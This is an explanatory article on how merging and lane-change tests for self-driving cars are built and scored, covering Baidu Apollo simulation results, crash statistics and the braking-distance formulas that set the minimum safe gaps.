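# Merging and lane-change tests for self-driving cars, and how to read their results

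## How a merging or lane-change test works

Merging and lane-change tests check how safely an automated driving system (the hardware and software that drive a car in place of a human) enters a lane where other vehicles are already moving. The car must find a long enough gap, decide in time whether to go or wait, and still be able to brake for whatever is ahead once it has moved over. Researchers do most of this testing in simulators. Approval authorities also use test tracks and public roads.

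Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran one such test on Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. In the simulation, a car driven by Apollo travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h) on a slip road with a yield sign, 17.3 m before the road joins a main road. Apollo needs exactly that distance to stop from that speed, so it can still wait. The main road has a speed limit of 80 km/h, and a second car is coming along it from behind. A third vehicle is 21.8 m past the junction, and the test assumes the worst case, that it is standing still. When the second car was 100 m from the junction, Apollo waited and let it pass. When the second car was 105 m away, Apollo went first and there was no collision. Both runs count as safe, though a difference of five metres, less than a quarter of a second at 80 km/h, changed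 Apollo's decision.

The car under test is the *ego vehicle*. The *arriving vehicle* comes from behind in the lane that the ego vehicle wants to enter, and it has priority. The *front vehicle* is ahead in that same lane, and the *merge point* is where the paths of the ego vehicle and the arriving vehicle join. Six numbers then describe the situation:

| Quantity | Symbol | Value in the Apollo test |
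|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle's distance to the merge point | $x_e$ | 17.3 m |
| Ego vehicle's speed | $v_e$ | 10 m/s |
| Rear gap: arriving vehicle's distance to the merge point | $x_a$ | 100 m or 105 m |
| Arriving vehicle's speed | $v_a$ | at most 80 km/h (22.2 m/s) |
| Front gap: distance from the merge point to the front vehicle | $x_f$ | 21.8 m |
| Front vehicle's speed | $v_f$ | 0 in the worst case |

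Both gaps in the table are measured from the merge point. In other tests, the rear gap is the free distance between the two vehicles, so the same situation can have two different rear gaps depending on the definition used.

The arriving vehicle in the Apollo test could also react. Apollo merged safely at 105 m without full acceleration, partly because the arriving vehicle slowed when it detected the ego vehicle nearing the merge point.

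### Merges, lane changes and cut-ins

A lane change is nearly the same problem as a merge from a side road. Li and colleagues treat it as a special case of merging, in which the merge point is where the ego vehicle reaches the new lane and the vehicle coming up behind in that lane has priority. On the slip road the ego vehicle speeds up to get in ahead, whereas in the lane-change tests it holds its speed and travels 13.5 m to reach the other lane. A lane change also involves a fourth vehicle, the one ahead in the lane that the ego vehicle is leaving. Until the lane change begins, the ego vehicle must be able to stop behind it. Overtaking consists of two lane changes, one out and one back.

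In a cut-in, another vehicle changes lanes into the space in front of the ego vehicle. The test measures how the ego vehicle responds, mostly by braking, when the free road ahead of it suddenly shrinks. The driving system doesn't have to choose a gap, as it does when it changes lanes itself. A system can be good at responding to cut-ins and bad at choosing gaps, or the other way round, so a result for one should not be treated as a result for the other. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, has separate track tests for the car's own lane change and for a cut-in by another vehicle. Some cut-ins are so abrupt that no driver could prevent a crash, and regulators identify these using a simple simulated driver, called a reference driver model.

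### From a sentence to fixed numbers

A test usually begins as a description in words and is then made more specific. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) names three stages of this process. A *functional scenario* is the description in words. A *logical scenario* turns the description into variables and gives each one a range. A *concrete scenario* gives each variable a single value, such as 17.3 m for a distance. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) still builds on these terms.

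For the Apollo test, the functional scenario is something like "a car on a slip road gives way to traffic on a main road and then joins it". The logical scenario covers ego speeds from 0 to 15 m/s and front and rear gaps from 0 to 320 m. One concrete scenario within those ranges has an ego speed of 10 m/s, a rear gap of 105 m and a front gap of 21.8 m.

Official tests can leave much of this work to whoever runs them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which covers automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h, includes a yielding test for junctions and merging areas. The car approaches with the parking system active, and another vehicle with a claim to the right of way arrives "approximately at the same time". The tester must first turn that phrase into a distance and a speed. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria.

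Those criteria distinguish a *test case* from a scenario. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) follows the industry specification ISO/PAS 21448 in defining a test case as a scenario plus the conditions for passing and failing it. Menzel and colleagues use a longer list from ISO 26262, the standard for safety-critical electronics in vehicles. It requires an identifier, a reference to the item the test case verifies, the preconditions and configuration, the environmental conditions, the inputs over time, and the expected behaviour with its acceptable variations. For a merge, the expected behaviour is the hard part to specify. At a rear gap of 100 m, for example, it is unclear whether waiting is the right behaviour or only an acceptable one.

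"Fixed values" can cover only the starting conditions or the other vehicles' entire movement. In the 2024 Apollo tests, the test case set the starting positions and speeds, and after that the arriving vehicle drove itself. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) defines a test case as the ego vehicle's starting state plus the complete movement of every other vehicle, step by step. Under this definition, the arriving vehicle can't brake to compensate for a bad decision by the ego vehicle. This is a fair test of the ego vehicle, because the arriving vehicle has priority and only has to follow the traffic rules.

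The numbers can also come from recorded traffic. de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, took cut-ins from drone video of German motorways. Of the 2,992 they found, they kept the 362 in which the vehicle cutting in was close to the ego vehicle and clearly slower. In the simplest version, they reduced each cut-in to three speeds: the ego vehicle's forward speed, the other vehicle's forward speed and the other vehicle's sideways speed. They assumed that the other vehicle holds both speeds until it has moved 3.5 m sideways. Real drivers sometimes brake halfway through a lane change, and this version leaves that out. They also tried versions with more parameters, because the choice of parameters affects which runs end in failure.

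### One run, from generator to verdict

A run starts with the *test case generator*, a program that chooses the values. In the 2024 tests, it first used the car's braking and acceleration to calculate the tightest gaps in which a safe merge is possible. It then tried gaps around those values, first in 40 m steps and then in finer steps wherever the outcome switched from waiting to going. It left out combinations in which the arriving vehicle could not have stopped before reaching the front vehicle.

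The generator can make cases too easy. Li and colleagues consider a merge in which the ego vehicle and the arriving vehicle hold the same constant speed, and a collision is possible only while both are within 5 m of the merge point, so the two can collide only if their starting distances from that point differ by 10 m or less. Suppose the ego vehicle starts 100 m out and the arriving vehicle is equally likely to start anywhere along 320 m of road. A driving system that ignores other traffic would avoid a collision in about 15 runs out of 16. Li and colleagues therefore want every test case to be one that the ego vehicle fails unless it changes speed.

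Some test cases are also impossible to pass. Li and colleagues cite a manual review of 192 crashes that the testing tool AV-Fuzzer had produced by steering other vehicles into the ego vehicle's path. The reviewers attributed 151 of them to the other vehicles, and counting those as failures of the driving system would be a mistake. It would also be a mistake to test a system outside its *operational design domain*, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its developers designed it, for example by testing whether a valet-parking system can join a road at 80 km/h.

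The *simulator* places the test case's vehicles on a digital map, then runs in short cycles. In each cycle, it sends the driving system what is visible from the ego vehicle, including any signs and the positions and speeds of other vehicles. The driving system returns its next movement, and the simulator updates every vehicle. On a test track, a real car driving in real time replaces these simulated cycles. The record of a run is a sequence of snapshots, called scenes, that each give the state of every vehicle.

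In each cycle, a *modular* driving system, such as Apollo, passes information through separate components for tasks like perception, planning and control. An *end-to-end* system uses a trained neural network to turn sensor data more or less directly into a driving path or into steering and speed commands. Li and colleagues tested four systems of each type.

Finally, the *checker*, which the testing papers call an oracle, goes through the record and gives the run a *verdict*. A simple pass or fail would lose a lot of information, because a car can avoid crashing by never leaving the slip road. Li and colleagues therefore used separate verdicts for safe progress, in which the ego vehicle reaches the merge point first, and for safe waiting. Other verdicts cover collisions, software failures, and runs in which the ego vehicle stops partway and blocks the arriving vehicle.

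When two vehicles collide, the checker assigns fault to the one whose front end hit the other. This rule is easy to program, but it is a rough guide to blame in a merge. If a car pulls out far too late and is hit from behind, the driver who had priority is at fault under this rule. The checker also records which vehicle struck which, so a reader who disagrees with the rule can still use the results. Each verdict covers only one run, and some driving systems behave differently when testers repeat the same case.

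### Time to collision and time headway

Under a rule that only forbids collisions, a run that ends with 10 cm to spare gets the same verdict as one with 30 m to spare, so many testers also measure closeness in seconds.

*Time to collision* (TTC) is the time left before two vehicles hit if both keep their course and speed. It equals the distance between them divided by their closing speed, so a 30 m gap closing at 10 m/s gives a TTC of 3 s. *Time headway* is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the follower's own speed. If the follower in this example is travelling at 25 m/s, its headway is 1.2 s. If the vehicle ahead were also travelling at 25 m/s, the gap would not be closing and there would be no finite TTC. The headway would still be 1.2 s, however, and the follower would have little time to respond if the vehicle ahead braked hard.

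De Gelder and Op den Camp simulated each of their 362 cut-ins at ten starting headways, from 2 s down to 0.2 s. They varied the headway because the recorded traffic contained no collisions or near-collisions, so the original distances would have produced no collisions in simulation. They then applied three criteria separately: no collision, a TTC that stays above 1 s, and a "brake threat number" below 0.8. The brake threat number measures how hard it would be to avoid a crash by braking. A value of 0 means there is no threat, and a value above 1 means braking cannot prevent the crash.

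A run that comes within 0.8 s of a collision passes under the first criterion and fails under the second. The opposite can also happen. In some runs, the other vehicle hit the ego vehicle from the side without ever having been in front of it, so the simulation never calculated a TTC and the collision did not count as a TTC failure. A pass rate for a cut-in test is therefore hard to interpret unless the criterion is reported with it.

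### Simulator, test track and public road

How much the tester controls depends on the setting. In a simulator, the tester can set the map, the weather and the movement of every vehicle, and can create a near-crash without endangering anyone. On a closed track, the car and its brakes are real, and the tester can still direct the other vehicles. On a public road, the tester chooses the route but can't control the other traffic. A tester who needs an arriving vehicle exactly 100 m from the merge point at the right moment, with a stopped vehicle beyond, could wait a very long time.

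Regulators test different things in different settings. Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, lane changes and cut-ins are tested on a track, while responses to different road geometries and national traffic rules are tested on the road. A UN vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The proposed global technical regulation requires manufacturers to test virtually, on tracks and in real-world conditions, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

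## Why merging and lane changes are standard test cases

A merging car has to deal with traffic behind it and ahead of it at the same time. Accelerating helps it stay clear of the vehicle approaching from behind, but the faster it is going at the merge point, the more road it needs to stop behind the vehicle ahead.

Li and colleagues divide the manoeuvre into two phases. In the *caution phase*, the ego vehicle approaches the merge point, slows down if necessary and waits until it can go. Before a lane change, this means staying in the current lane. In the *progress phase*, the ego vehicle moves as quickly as it can to avoid the arriving vehicle, while still being able to avoid the vehicle in front. To go from the first phase to the second, the driving system has to predict where a vehicle coming from behind, often a faster one, will be in a few seconds. It must respect that vehicle's priority,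 decide whether to wait or go, and leave itself room to brake after entering. Most of the accidents in the 2024 tests came from this transition, when driving systems overestimated what the car could do.

A car-following test covers only the last of these abilities. The ego vehicle stays in its lane behind another vehicle, which may slow down or brake hard, and the test checks whether the ego vehicle keeps enough distance. It doesn't have to give way or choose a gap, and slowing down is nearly always safe. In a merge, slowing down can be unsafe, because a car that brakes after its front end has passed the merge point becomes an obstacle for the arriving vehicle. Li and colleagues leave plain road-following out of their tests because they consider it less complex and partly covered by the other manoeuvres.

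*Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026) distinguishes crash avoidance from conflict avoidance. *Crash avoidance* is an immediate action, such as braking, when a crash is imminent. *Conflict avoidance* is everything a driver does earlier to keep such a situation from developing. Automatic emergency braking provides only crash avoidance, but a driving system needs both because it is responsible for the whole driving task. Merging tests focus on conflict avoidance because the ego vehicle's own decision to merge can create the conflict.

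### How often human drivers crash in these manoeuvres

In *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research*, Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa (2007) sorted US crashes by what the vehicles were doing just before the crash. They worked with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and used data from 2004. That year, police reported about 5,942,000 crashes involving at least one light vehicle, such as a car, van, SUV or light pickup truck.

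In 338,000 of these crashes, or 5.69%, a vehicle changing lanes moved into another vehicle travelling in the same direction. This was the fifth most common of the 37 scenarios. Merging accounted for 8% of the lane-change crashes, or about 27,000, and passing another vehicle for 15%. The typical case was an ordinary lane change in an urban area, in daylight and clear weather, on a road with a speed limit of at least 55 mph (89 km/h).

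People in lane-change crashes were less than half as likely to be seriously injured or killed as people in light-vehicle crashes overall. About 884,000 people were involved in lane-change crashes, and 0.42% of them, or roughly 3,700, had serious, severe, critical or fatal injuries. Across all light-vehicle crashes, the figure was 0.97% of about 15 million people, or roughly 146,000. Lane-change crashes therefore accounted for about 2.5% of the people seriously injured or killed. One likely reason for the lower injury rate is that vehicles going the same way tend to be moving at similar speeds when they collide.

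The table compares lane changes with four other scenarios. The serious-injury column uses the same calculation for every row. "Functional years lost" adds the years of life lost to deaths and the years of normal functioning lost to injuries.

| Scenario in the 2004 data | Crashes | Share of crashes | Share of people seriously injured or killed | Share of functional years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
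| Changing lanes, same direction | 338,000 | 5.69% | 2.5% | 2.57% |
| Manoeuvring and closing in on a vehicle ahead | 85,000 | 1.44% | 0.9% | 0.67% |
| Manoeuvring into oncoming traffic | 15,000 | 0.26% | 0.9% | 1.14% |
| Closing in on a stopped vehicle | 975,000 | 16.41% | 10% | 8.69% |
| Losing control without a prior action such as turning or braking | 529,000 | 8.90% | 15% | 17.27% |

The second row matters for merging tests because it includes failures at the front gap. In a typical crash of this kind, a driver changes lanes or passes and then closes in on a vehicle ahead. Najm and colleagues count these crashes separately, so the 5.69% figure leaves out some lane-change crashes. However, not all 85,000 are lane-change crashes, since 22% involved a vehicle turning right.

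The table also shows why a merging test can't replace a car-following test. Crashes into vehicles that were stopped, slowing down or moving at a lower constant speed made up about 27% of the total, nearly five times the lane-change share.

More recent figures show a similar pattern, although they use a different category. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*, released in August 2025, covers about 6.1 million police-reported crashes and classifies collisions between moving vehicles by how they hit each other. Sideswipes accounted for 14.8% of all crashes, 7.5% of crashes with non-fatal injuries and 2.6% of fatal crashes. These percentages are a rough guide to lane changes, because a driver can sideswipe another car by drifting out of a lane, and a bad lane change can end in a rear-end collision.

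These figures don't give the risk of a single lane change, because police reports don't record how many lane changes drivers complete without a crash. The crash shares may also be a poor guide to what is difficult for driving systems. Najm and colleagues found inattention over-represented in human lane-change crashes, but a driving system that watches every lane continuously could still misjudge a speed or choose a bad gap. The crash shares justify including lane changes in a test programme, but the manoeuvre gets so much attention mainly because of the number of decisions it requires.

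### Where official catalogues place them

Crash catalogues have influenced vehicle tests for decades. General Motors produced an early one from 1991 national data and samples of police reports from two states. The company started with 100 scenarios, each covering about 1% of crashes, and combined similar ones to get 44. The US Department of Transportation had a separate list, which left out crashes involving more than two vehicles. Najm and colleagues combined the two lists into their 37 scenarios and named guidelines for objective test procedures as one of the intended uses.

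A 2019 update by Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues, *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data*, lists 36 scenarios in nine groups. One group is lane change. The others are rear-end, crossing paths, opposite direction, road departure, control loss, and crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and animals. The nine groups cover 89% of police-reported light-vehicle crashes and 94% of the fatal ones.

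The motorway scenarios in the international standard ISO 34502, and in the related Japanese project SAKURA, come from a grid that combines types of road section, actions by the ego vehicle and actions by another vehicle. A merge or lane change can therefore appear in several scenarios, depending on where it happens and which vehicle makes it. The grid can also include combinations that rarely appear in crash records, which is useful because self-driving cars may fail in different ways from human drivers. However, it doesn't show how common or harmful each combination is.

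### Whether a few basic cases can stand for many

No catalogue of test cases can list every situation, because positions and speeds can take endless values and a route can be any length. Li and colleagues argue that a small set of basic cases is enough because most of this variety doesn't change the decision the ego vehicle has to make.

In their scheme, a driving system meets three kinds of situation: a road with no junction in view, a merge and a crossing. They set the first aside, as described above. The other two cover four basic cases: merging includes joining from a side road and changing lanes, while crossing includes junctions with a yield sign and junctions with traffic lights. Overtaking counts as two lane changes, so it doesn't need its own case.

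In all four cases, the ego vehicle approaches an area where paths meet, with a front vehicle beyond it. An arriving vehicle also matters in every case except the crossing with traffic lights. In a crossing, the area where paths meet has a length that the ego vehicle must clear, while in a merge it is reduced to a point.

The argument has three premises:

- **Local context.** A road network is made up of a limited number of elements, such as motorway sections, roundabouts and merges, each with its own traffic rules. The ego vehicle needs only the rules for the element it is in.
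- **Local knowledge.** The ego vehicle can respond only to what it can see. Where its view ends, it must assume the worst: an obstacle ahead, and a vehicle on the main road approaching at the speed limit.
- **Responsibility set by right of way.** Traffic rules give each vehicle a stretch of free space, and each vehicle is responsible only for driving safely within its own. If all of them do so, there are no collisions.

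Under the second premise, poor visibility can be treated as a rear gap. If a wall hides the main road beyond 60 m, the ego vehicle must act as if a vehicle were 60 m away and travelling at the speed limit, so the test is the same as one with a 60 m rear gap. Apollo waited at 100 m in the earlier example, so it should wait here too, even if the road behind the wall is empty.

Under the third premise, the ego vehicle has to consider only the nearest vehicle ahead and at most one arriving vehicle from each entrance to the junction, so a scene with twenty vehicles can shrink to three. Li and colleagues also cite a proof from work on driving systems designed to be safe from the outset. It shows that if a vehicle drives safely and legally in each successive situation, it drives safely and legally along the whole route.

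Overtaking on a two-way road fits this scheme less well than overtaking on a motorway. The main danger is an oncoming vehicle, and if both vehicles are travelling at 80 km/h, the gap between them closes at about 44 m/s. The ego vehicle must return to its own lane before they meet, so it can't treat moving out and moving back as separate decisions. These crashes are rare but severe. In the 2004 data, crashes in which a manoeuvring vehicle moved into oncoming traffic accounted for about two lost functional years each, roughly ten times as many as same-direction lane-change crashes. Good results in lane-change tests shouldn't be taken as evidence about this kind of overtaking.

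### Dense traffic

The third premise is least likely to hold in dense traffic. If vehicles on the 80 km/h main road pass a given point every 2 seconds, their front ends are about 44 m apart. Apollo accepted a rear gap of 105 m and rejected one of 100 m, so if it kept to that threshold, it would wait until the traffic thinned out.

Human drivers usually manage to merge even when they don't have priority. They signal, match the speed of the traffic and edge towards a space, and someone on the main road slows down or moves over. If nobody does, the merging driver tries the next space. Each driver responds to the other, so the outcome depends on more than who has priority. In the scheme of Li and colleagues, the ego vehicle responds to the arriving vehicle, but the arriving vehicle is entitled to carry on as if the ego vehicle weren't there.

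A test case can rule out this kind of negotiation. In the 2025 paper by Li and colleagues, the other vehicles follow fixed movements, so the ego vehicle can't get them to open a gap by signalling or changing speed. Such a test can't show whether the driving system recognises when another driver is offering to let it in, or whether it makes its own intentions clear enough for another driver to do so.

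The critical cases allow for an arriving vehicle travelling at the speed limit. This is a sensible precaution on an open road, but in a queue moving at 10 km/h on an 80 km/h road, it requires a far longer gap than necessary.

Li and colleagues limit the 2025 argument to what they call nominal conditions, in which road markings and signs make priority clear, there are no temporary construction sites and everyone obeys the traffic rules. Real traffic often doesn't meet these conditions. In the 2004 data, for example, 12% of the light-vehicle drivers involved in crashes were speeding, and an arriving vehicle that exceeds the speed limit needs more room than the basic case allows.

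The basic cases are therefore more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. A driving system that misjudges one arriving vehicle on a clear road has a defect, and it probably won't do better in heavy traffic. A system that passes has shown that it can merge when the rules determine who goes first. Separate tests, with other vehicles that respond realistically, are needed for merges where drivers have to work that out between them.

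### Why excessive waiting is also a fault

A driving system could pass every collision check by refusing every difficult gap. Li and colleagues count this over-caution as a defect, though a minor one compared with an accident, because it wastes road space and can cause congestion. They judge the car by what it can do. If it could merge safely with a given rear gap and front gap, it could also merge safely when both are larger, so waiting in that case is a loss of performance.

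Under this standard, a car can let some usable gaps go by without being at fault. Careful human drivers do the same, and one refusal delays the car by a few seconds. Refusing one usable gap after another is a problem. A useful test would therefore record how many gaps the car refused, how large they were and how long it waited.

Waiting can also make the merge itself harder. Suppose the ego vehicle accelerates at a steady 2 m/s² and the arriving vehicle holds 80 km/h. While the ego vehicle is building up to that speed, the arriving vehicle gains on it by

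$$\frac{(v_a - v_e)^2}{2a}$$

where $a$ is the ego vehicle's acceleration. If the ego vehicle enters at 10 m/s, the arriving vehicle gains about 37 m. If the ego vehicle has stopped and must start from rest, the figure is about 123 m. A system that turns down a usable gap and stops may then need one more than three times as long if it is to avoid making the arriving vehicle slow down.

A car that stops unexpectedly on a slip road also risks being hit from behind. Running into a stopped vehicle was the most common crash scenario in the 2004 data. In about half of those crashes, the vehicle in front had just slowed to a stop, typically at a traffic sign or signal or before a turn. The driver behind is usually expected to keep enough distance, but a driver looking over a shoulder at the main road may assume that the car ahead has gone.

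### What a collision count misses

Some test methods define safety only as the absence of collisions, while others also check for traffic violations. This choice can determine whether a merge passes. If the ego vehicle pulls out in front of an arriving vehicle, the other driver may prevent a crash by braking hard. The ego vehicle has still violated that driver's right of way, but a test that counts only collisions scores the run the same as one where the arriving vehicle never had to slow down.

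A lane-change crash may not involve the vehicle that caused it. Of the 338,000 lane-change crashes in the 2004 data, 29,000 involved only one vehicle, most likely because a driver swerved to avoid contact and then hit something else or left the road. A simulation checker that detects only contact between the ego vehicle and other vehicles would miss a crash like this.

It can also be hard to tell from a collision-free run how the driving system made its decision. Besides merges that are too easy, Li and colleagues give the example of a car that approaches a green light and can pass through without adjusting its driving. An observer can't tell whether the system checked the light or would have driven through regardless.

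Passengers may also judge two collision-free runs very differently. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) is based on 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people, who watched short video clips of motorway events involving an automated car and rated the most dangerous moment in each clip. Three of the four types of event involved merging, and in one of these the automated car itself joined the main road. The study used the ratings to estimate how perceived risk rose and fell over time. Clips with similar peaks could differ in average perceived risk, because it passed quickly in some and lasted in others.

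## The distances and speeds that decide a merge

Li and colleagues express the competing constraints from traffic behind and ahead as three inequalities, which give the smallest rear and front gaps that a particular car can use. A test case with exactly those gaps is the *critical case*, the tightest one that the car can still complete safely.

### Braking and acceleration

The calculation needs three functions that describe the car:

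- $B(v)$ is the *braking distance*, the length of road the car needs to stop from speed $v$.
- $AT(v,x)$ is the *acceleration time*, the time the car needs to cover a distance $x$ if it starts at speed $v$ and accelerates.
- $AV(v,x)$ is the speed the car has reached at the end of that distance.

Apollo's software defines how fast the car may speed up and slow down, so Li and colleagues could calculate all three. Apollo accelerates at no more than 2 m/s², brakes at no more than 6 m/s², and changes either rate gradually. In a stop from 80 km/h, the car covers 59.5 m: 31.1 m while the braking builds up to its maximum, 19.4 m at full braking, and 9.0 m while the braking eases off.

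| Speed | 5 m/s | 10 m/s | 15 m/s | 20 m/s | 22.2 m/s (80 km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's braking distance | 6.1 m | 17.3 m | 31.7 m | 50.0 m | 59.5 m |

These distances start when the car begins to brake, so they include no time for noticing a hazard. They also apply only to a car that isn't already braking. Apollo needs 31.7 m from a steady 15 m/s, but only another 20.4 m if it has slowed to 15 m/s while braking from 20 m/s, because the brakes are already on.

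The driving software built into the Carla simulator has no published limits of this kind. Li and colleagues found its braking distance by experiment. They put an obstacle in front of the car and moved it further away until the car stopped in time.

### The three conditions for a merge

The first condition is about waiting. As long as the ego vehicle hasn't committed itself, it must be able to stop before the merge point:

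$$B(v_e) \le x_e$$

At 10 m/s, Apollo needs 17.3 m, which is its starting distance in the earlier example, so it starts at the last point where more than one option is open to it.

The second condition gives the rear gap. The ego vehicle takes $AT(v_e,x_e)$ seconds to reach the merge point. Meanwhile the arriving vehicle, which may be travelling at the speed limit $v_l$, covers $v_l \cdot AT(v_e,x_e)$ metres. The distance it has left must be long enough for it to stop:

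$$x_a \ge v_l \cdot AT(v_e,x_e) + B(v_l)$$

Starting at 10 m/s, Apollo covers the 17.3 m in 1.6 s. At 80 km/h, the arriving vehicle travels 35.6 m in that time and needs another 59.5 m to stop, so the rear gap must be at least 95.1 m.

The third condition gives the front gap. The ego vehicle reaches the merge point at speed $AV(v_e,x_e)$ and must then be able to stop behind the front vehicle, which may be standing still:

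$$x_f \ge B(AV(v_e,x_e))$$

Apollo is travelling at about 11.7 m/s by then and needs 21.8 m to stop. This is the front gap in the Apollo example at the start. Apollo began to merge between 100 m and 105 m, slightly above the calculated minimum of 95.1 m.

The same steps give the critical gaps for other starting speeds. In each row, the car starts at its own braking distance from the merge point.

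| Ego speed at the start | Distance to merge point | Time to reach it | Speed on reaching it | Rear gap needed | Front gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0 m | 0 s | 0 m/s | 59.5 m | 0 m |
| 5 m/s | 6.1 m | 1.1 s | 5.8 m/s | 84.1 m | 7.6 m |
| 10 m/s | 17.3 m | 1.6 s | 11.7 m/s | 95.1 m | 21.8 m |
| 15 m/s | 31.7 m | 2.0 s | 17.4 m/s | 103.3 m | 40.1 m |

A faster car appears to need more room behind it only because it starts further from the merge point. If every car started 20 m from that point, a faster car would need less room. Apollo takes 5.0 s to cover 20 m from a standstill, 2.9 s from 5 m/s and 1.8 s from 10 m/s, so it would need rear gaps of about 171 m, 124 m and 100 m.

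In the first row, the car is already at the merge point, so the formula includes no time for getting there, and 59.5 m is only the distance in which the arriving vehicle can stop. It doesn't mean a car can pull out from rest 60 m ahead of traffic without making anyone brake.

### The same calculation for a lane change

In the lane-change tests, the ego vehicle holds its speed and travels 13.5 m to reach the new lane. The time it needs is therefore $x_e/v_e$, and its speed on arrival is still $v_e$. The conditions become

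$$x_a \ge v_l \cdot \frac{x_e}{v_e} + B(v_l) \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_f \ge B(v_e)$$

At 10 m/s, the ego vehicle takes 1.35 s to travel 13.5 m. In that time, a vehicle arriving at 80 km/h covers 30.0 m. It needs another 59.5 m to stop, so the rear gap is 89.5 m. The front gap is 17.3 m, which is Apollo's braking distance from 10 m/s.

| Ego speed | Time to reach the new lane | Rear gap needed | Front gap needed | Both gaps together |
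|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.7 s | 119.5 m | 6.1 m | 125.6 m |
| 10 m/s | 1.35 s | 89.5 m | 17.3 m | 106.8 m |
| 15 m/s | 0.9 s | 79.5 m | 31.7 m | 111.2 m |
| 20 m/s | 0.68 s | 74.5 m | 50.0 m | 124.5 m |

A slower car needs more room behind because it takes longer to reach the new lane, and the vehicle approaching in that lane gets closer in the meantime. It needs less room in front because it can stop in a shorter distance. Since driving slower increases one distance and reduces the other, neither a very low nor a very high speed makes the manoeuvre easy. Of the four speeds, 10 m/s is the one at which the car needs the shortest free stretch of lane overall.

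Sometimes no speed makes a merge safe. Suppose the rear gap is 90 m and the front gap is 15 m. The ego vehicle must be going at least 9.8 m/s to satisfy the rear condition, but it needs nearly 17 m to stop from that speed. If it slows enough to stop within 15 m, the rear gap is too short, so the only safe decision is to stay in lane.

Until the lane change begins, the ego vehicle must also be able to stop behind the vehicle ahead in its current lane. At 10 m/s, that again takes 17.3 m. A gap of that length is enough to decide on the lane change safely, but not to abandon it later. If the vehicle ahead is stationary, only 3.8 m remains after the ego vehicle has travelled 13.5 m. To abandon the lane change at that point and still stop in its old lane, it would need to start with a gap of 30.8 m.

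### Every test case needs a safe way through

Li and colleagues use the inequalities to accept only test cases in which the car being tested has at least one safe manoeuvre, given its brakes and acceleration.

Many other test methods have no such check, and the AV-Fuzzer crashes are not an isolated example. Li and colleagues (2025) cite a study in which the other vehicles started at random positions, held a constant speed, and were responsible for all 1,109 crashes. They also cite a review that found the other vehicles responsible for 10 of 31 crashes generated by a tool called DriveFuzz.

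Another way to check that a test case can be passed safely is to have a reference controller, a separate driving program, attempt it first. If the controller succeeds, a safe manoeuvre exists. But a better driver might pass a case that the controller fails, so the tester may throw out some of the most useful cases. Calculating the limit from the car's abilities avoids this problem, but only in situations simple enough to calculate.

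In the 2025 paper, one test case is harder than another if every manoeuvre that is safe in the harder case is also safe in the easier one. Moving either the arriving vehicle or the front vehicle closer, speeding up the arriving vehicle, or slowing the front vehicle can only remove safe manoeuvres. The hardest version of any merge therefore has an arriving vehicle at the speed limit and a stationary front vehicle. That leaves four numbers to choose: the ego vehicle's distance and speed, the rear gap and the front gap.

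A driving system that passes the critical case should also pass every case with larger gaps. Li and colleagues call this property *rationality*. If a system has it, a few tests near the critical gaps could replace thousands of easier ones. The derivation doesn't guarantee that real driving systems have this property, so it has to be tested.

The critical gaps are also worst-case values. The calculation assumes that the ego vehicle approaches as fast as it safely can and accelerates as hard as it can, and that the arriving vehicle doesn't brake until the ego vehicle reaches the merge point. If the arriving vehicle slows down earlier, a merge into a shorter gap can be safe. An ego vehicle that merges when the rear gap is below the critical value hasn't necessarily made a mistake, but it is relying on the arriving vehicle to slow down early. If it crashes when both gaps are above the critical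 values, it failed to take a safe manoeuvre that was available.

### Who has to brake

The 2025 paper uses a shorter rear gap. Li and colleagues now require only that the ego vehicle reach the merge point before the arriving vehicle does:

$$x_a \ge v_l \cdot AT(v_e,x_e)$$

The calculation no longer includes the arriving vehicle's braking distance, which made up 59.5 m of the 89.5 m in the lane change at 10 m/s. This leaves 30.0 m if the ego vehicle holds its speed.

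The 2024 condition assumes that the arriving vehicle can and will brake if necessary. When the ego vehicle enters the lane, the arriving vehicle still has enough road to stop completely, so there would be no crash even if the ego vehicle broke down at the merge point.

The 2025 condition works for a crossing, where the two vehicles separate after their paths meet, but in a merge they continue along the same lane. At the limit of 30.0 m, both reach the merge point at the same moment, with the arriving vehicle going 12.2 m/s faster. Braking from there could not prevent a collision. In this version, the critical rear gap is the gap below which the arriving vehicle reaches the merge point before the ego vehicle, and a safe merge needs a larger gap.

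If no vehicle has to brake, the rear gap must also include the 37.3 m that the arriving vehicle gains on the ego vehicle while the ego vehicle accelerates to 80 km/h at 2 m/s².

| What the rear gap has to allow for in a lane change at 10 m/s | Rear gap needed |
|---|---|
| The ego vehicle gets to the new lane first (2025) | 30.0 m |
| The ego vehicle then accelerates to 80 km/h and nobody brakes | 67.3 m |
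| The arriving vehicle can stop before the merge point (2024) | 89.5 m |

The middle row leaves out the length of the ego vehicle and any spare distance. It also applies only if the road ahead is clear. If the front vehicle is stationary, as in the critical case, the ego vehicle can't accelerate to 80 km/h, and the arriving vehicle has to brake however large the rear gap is.

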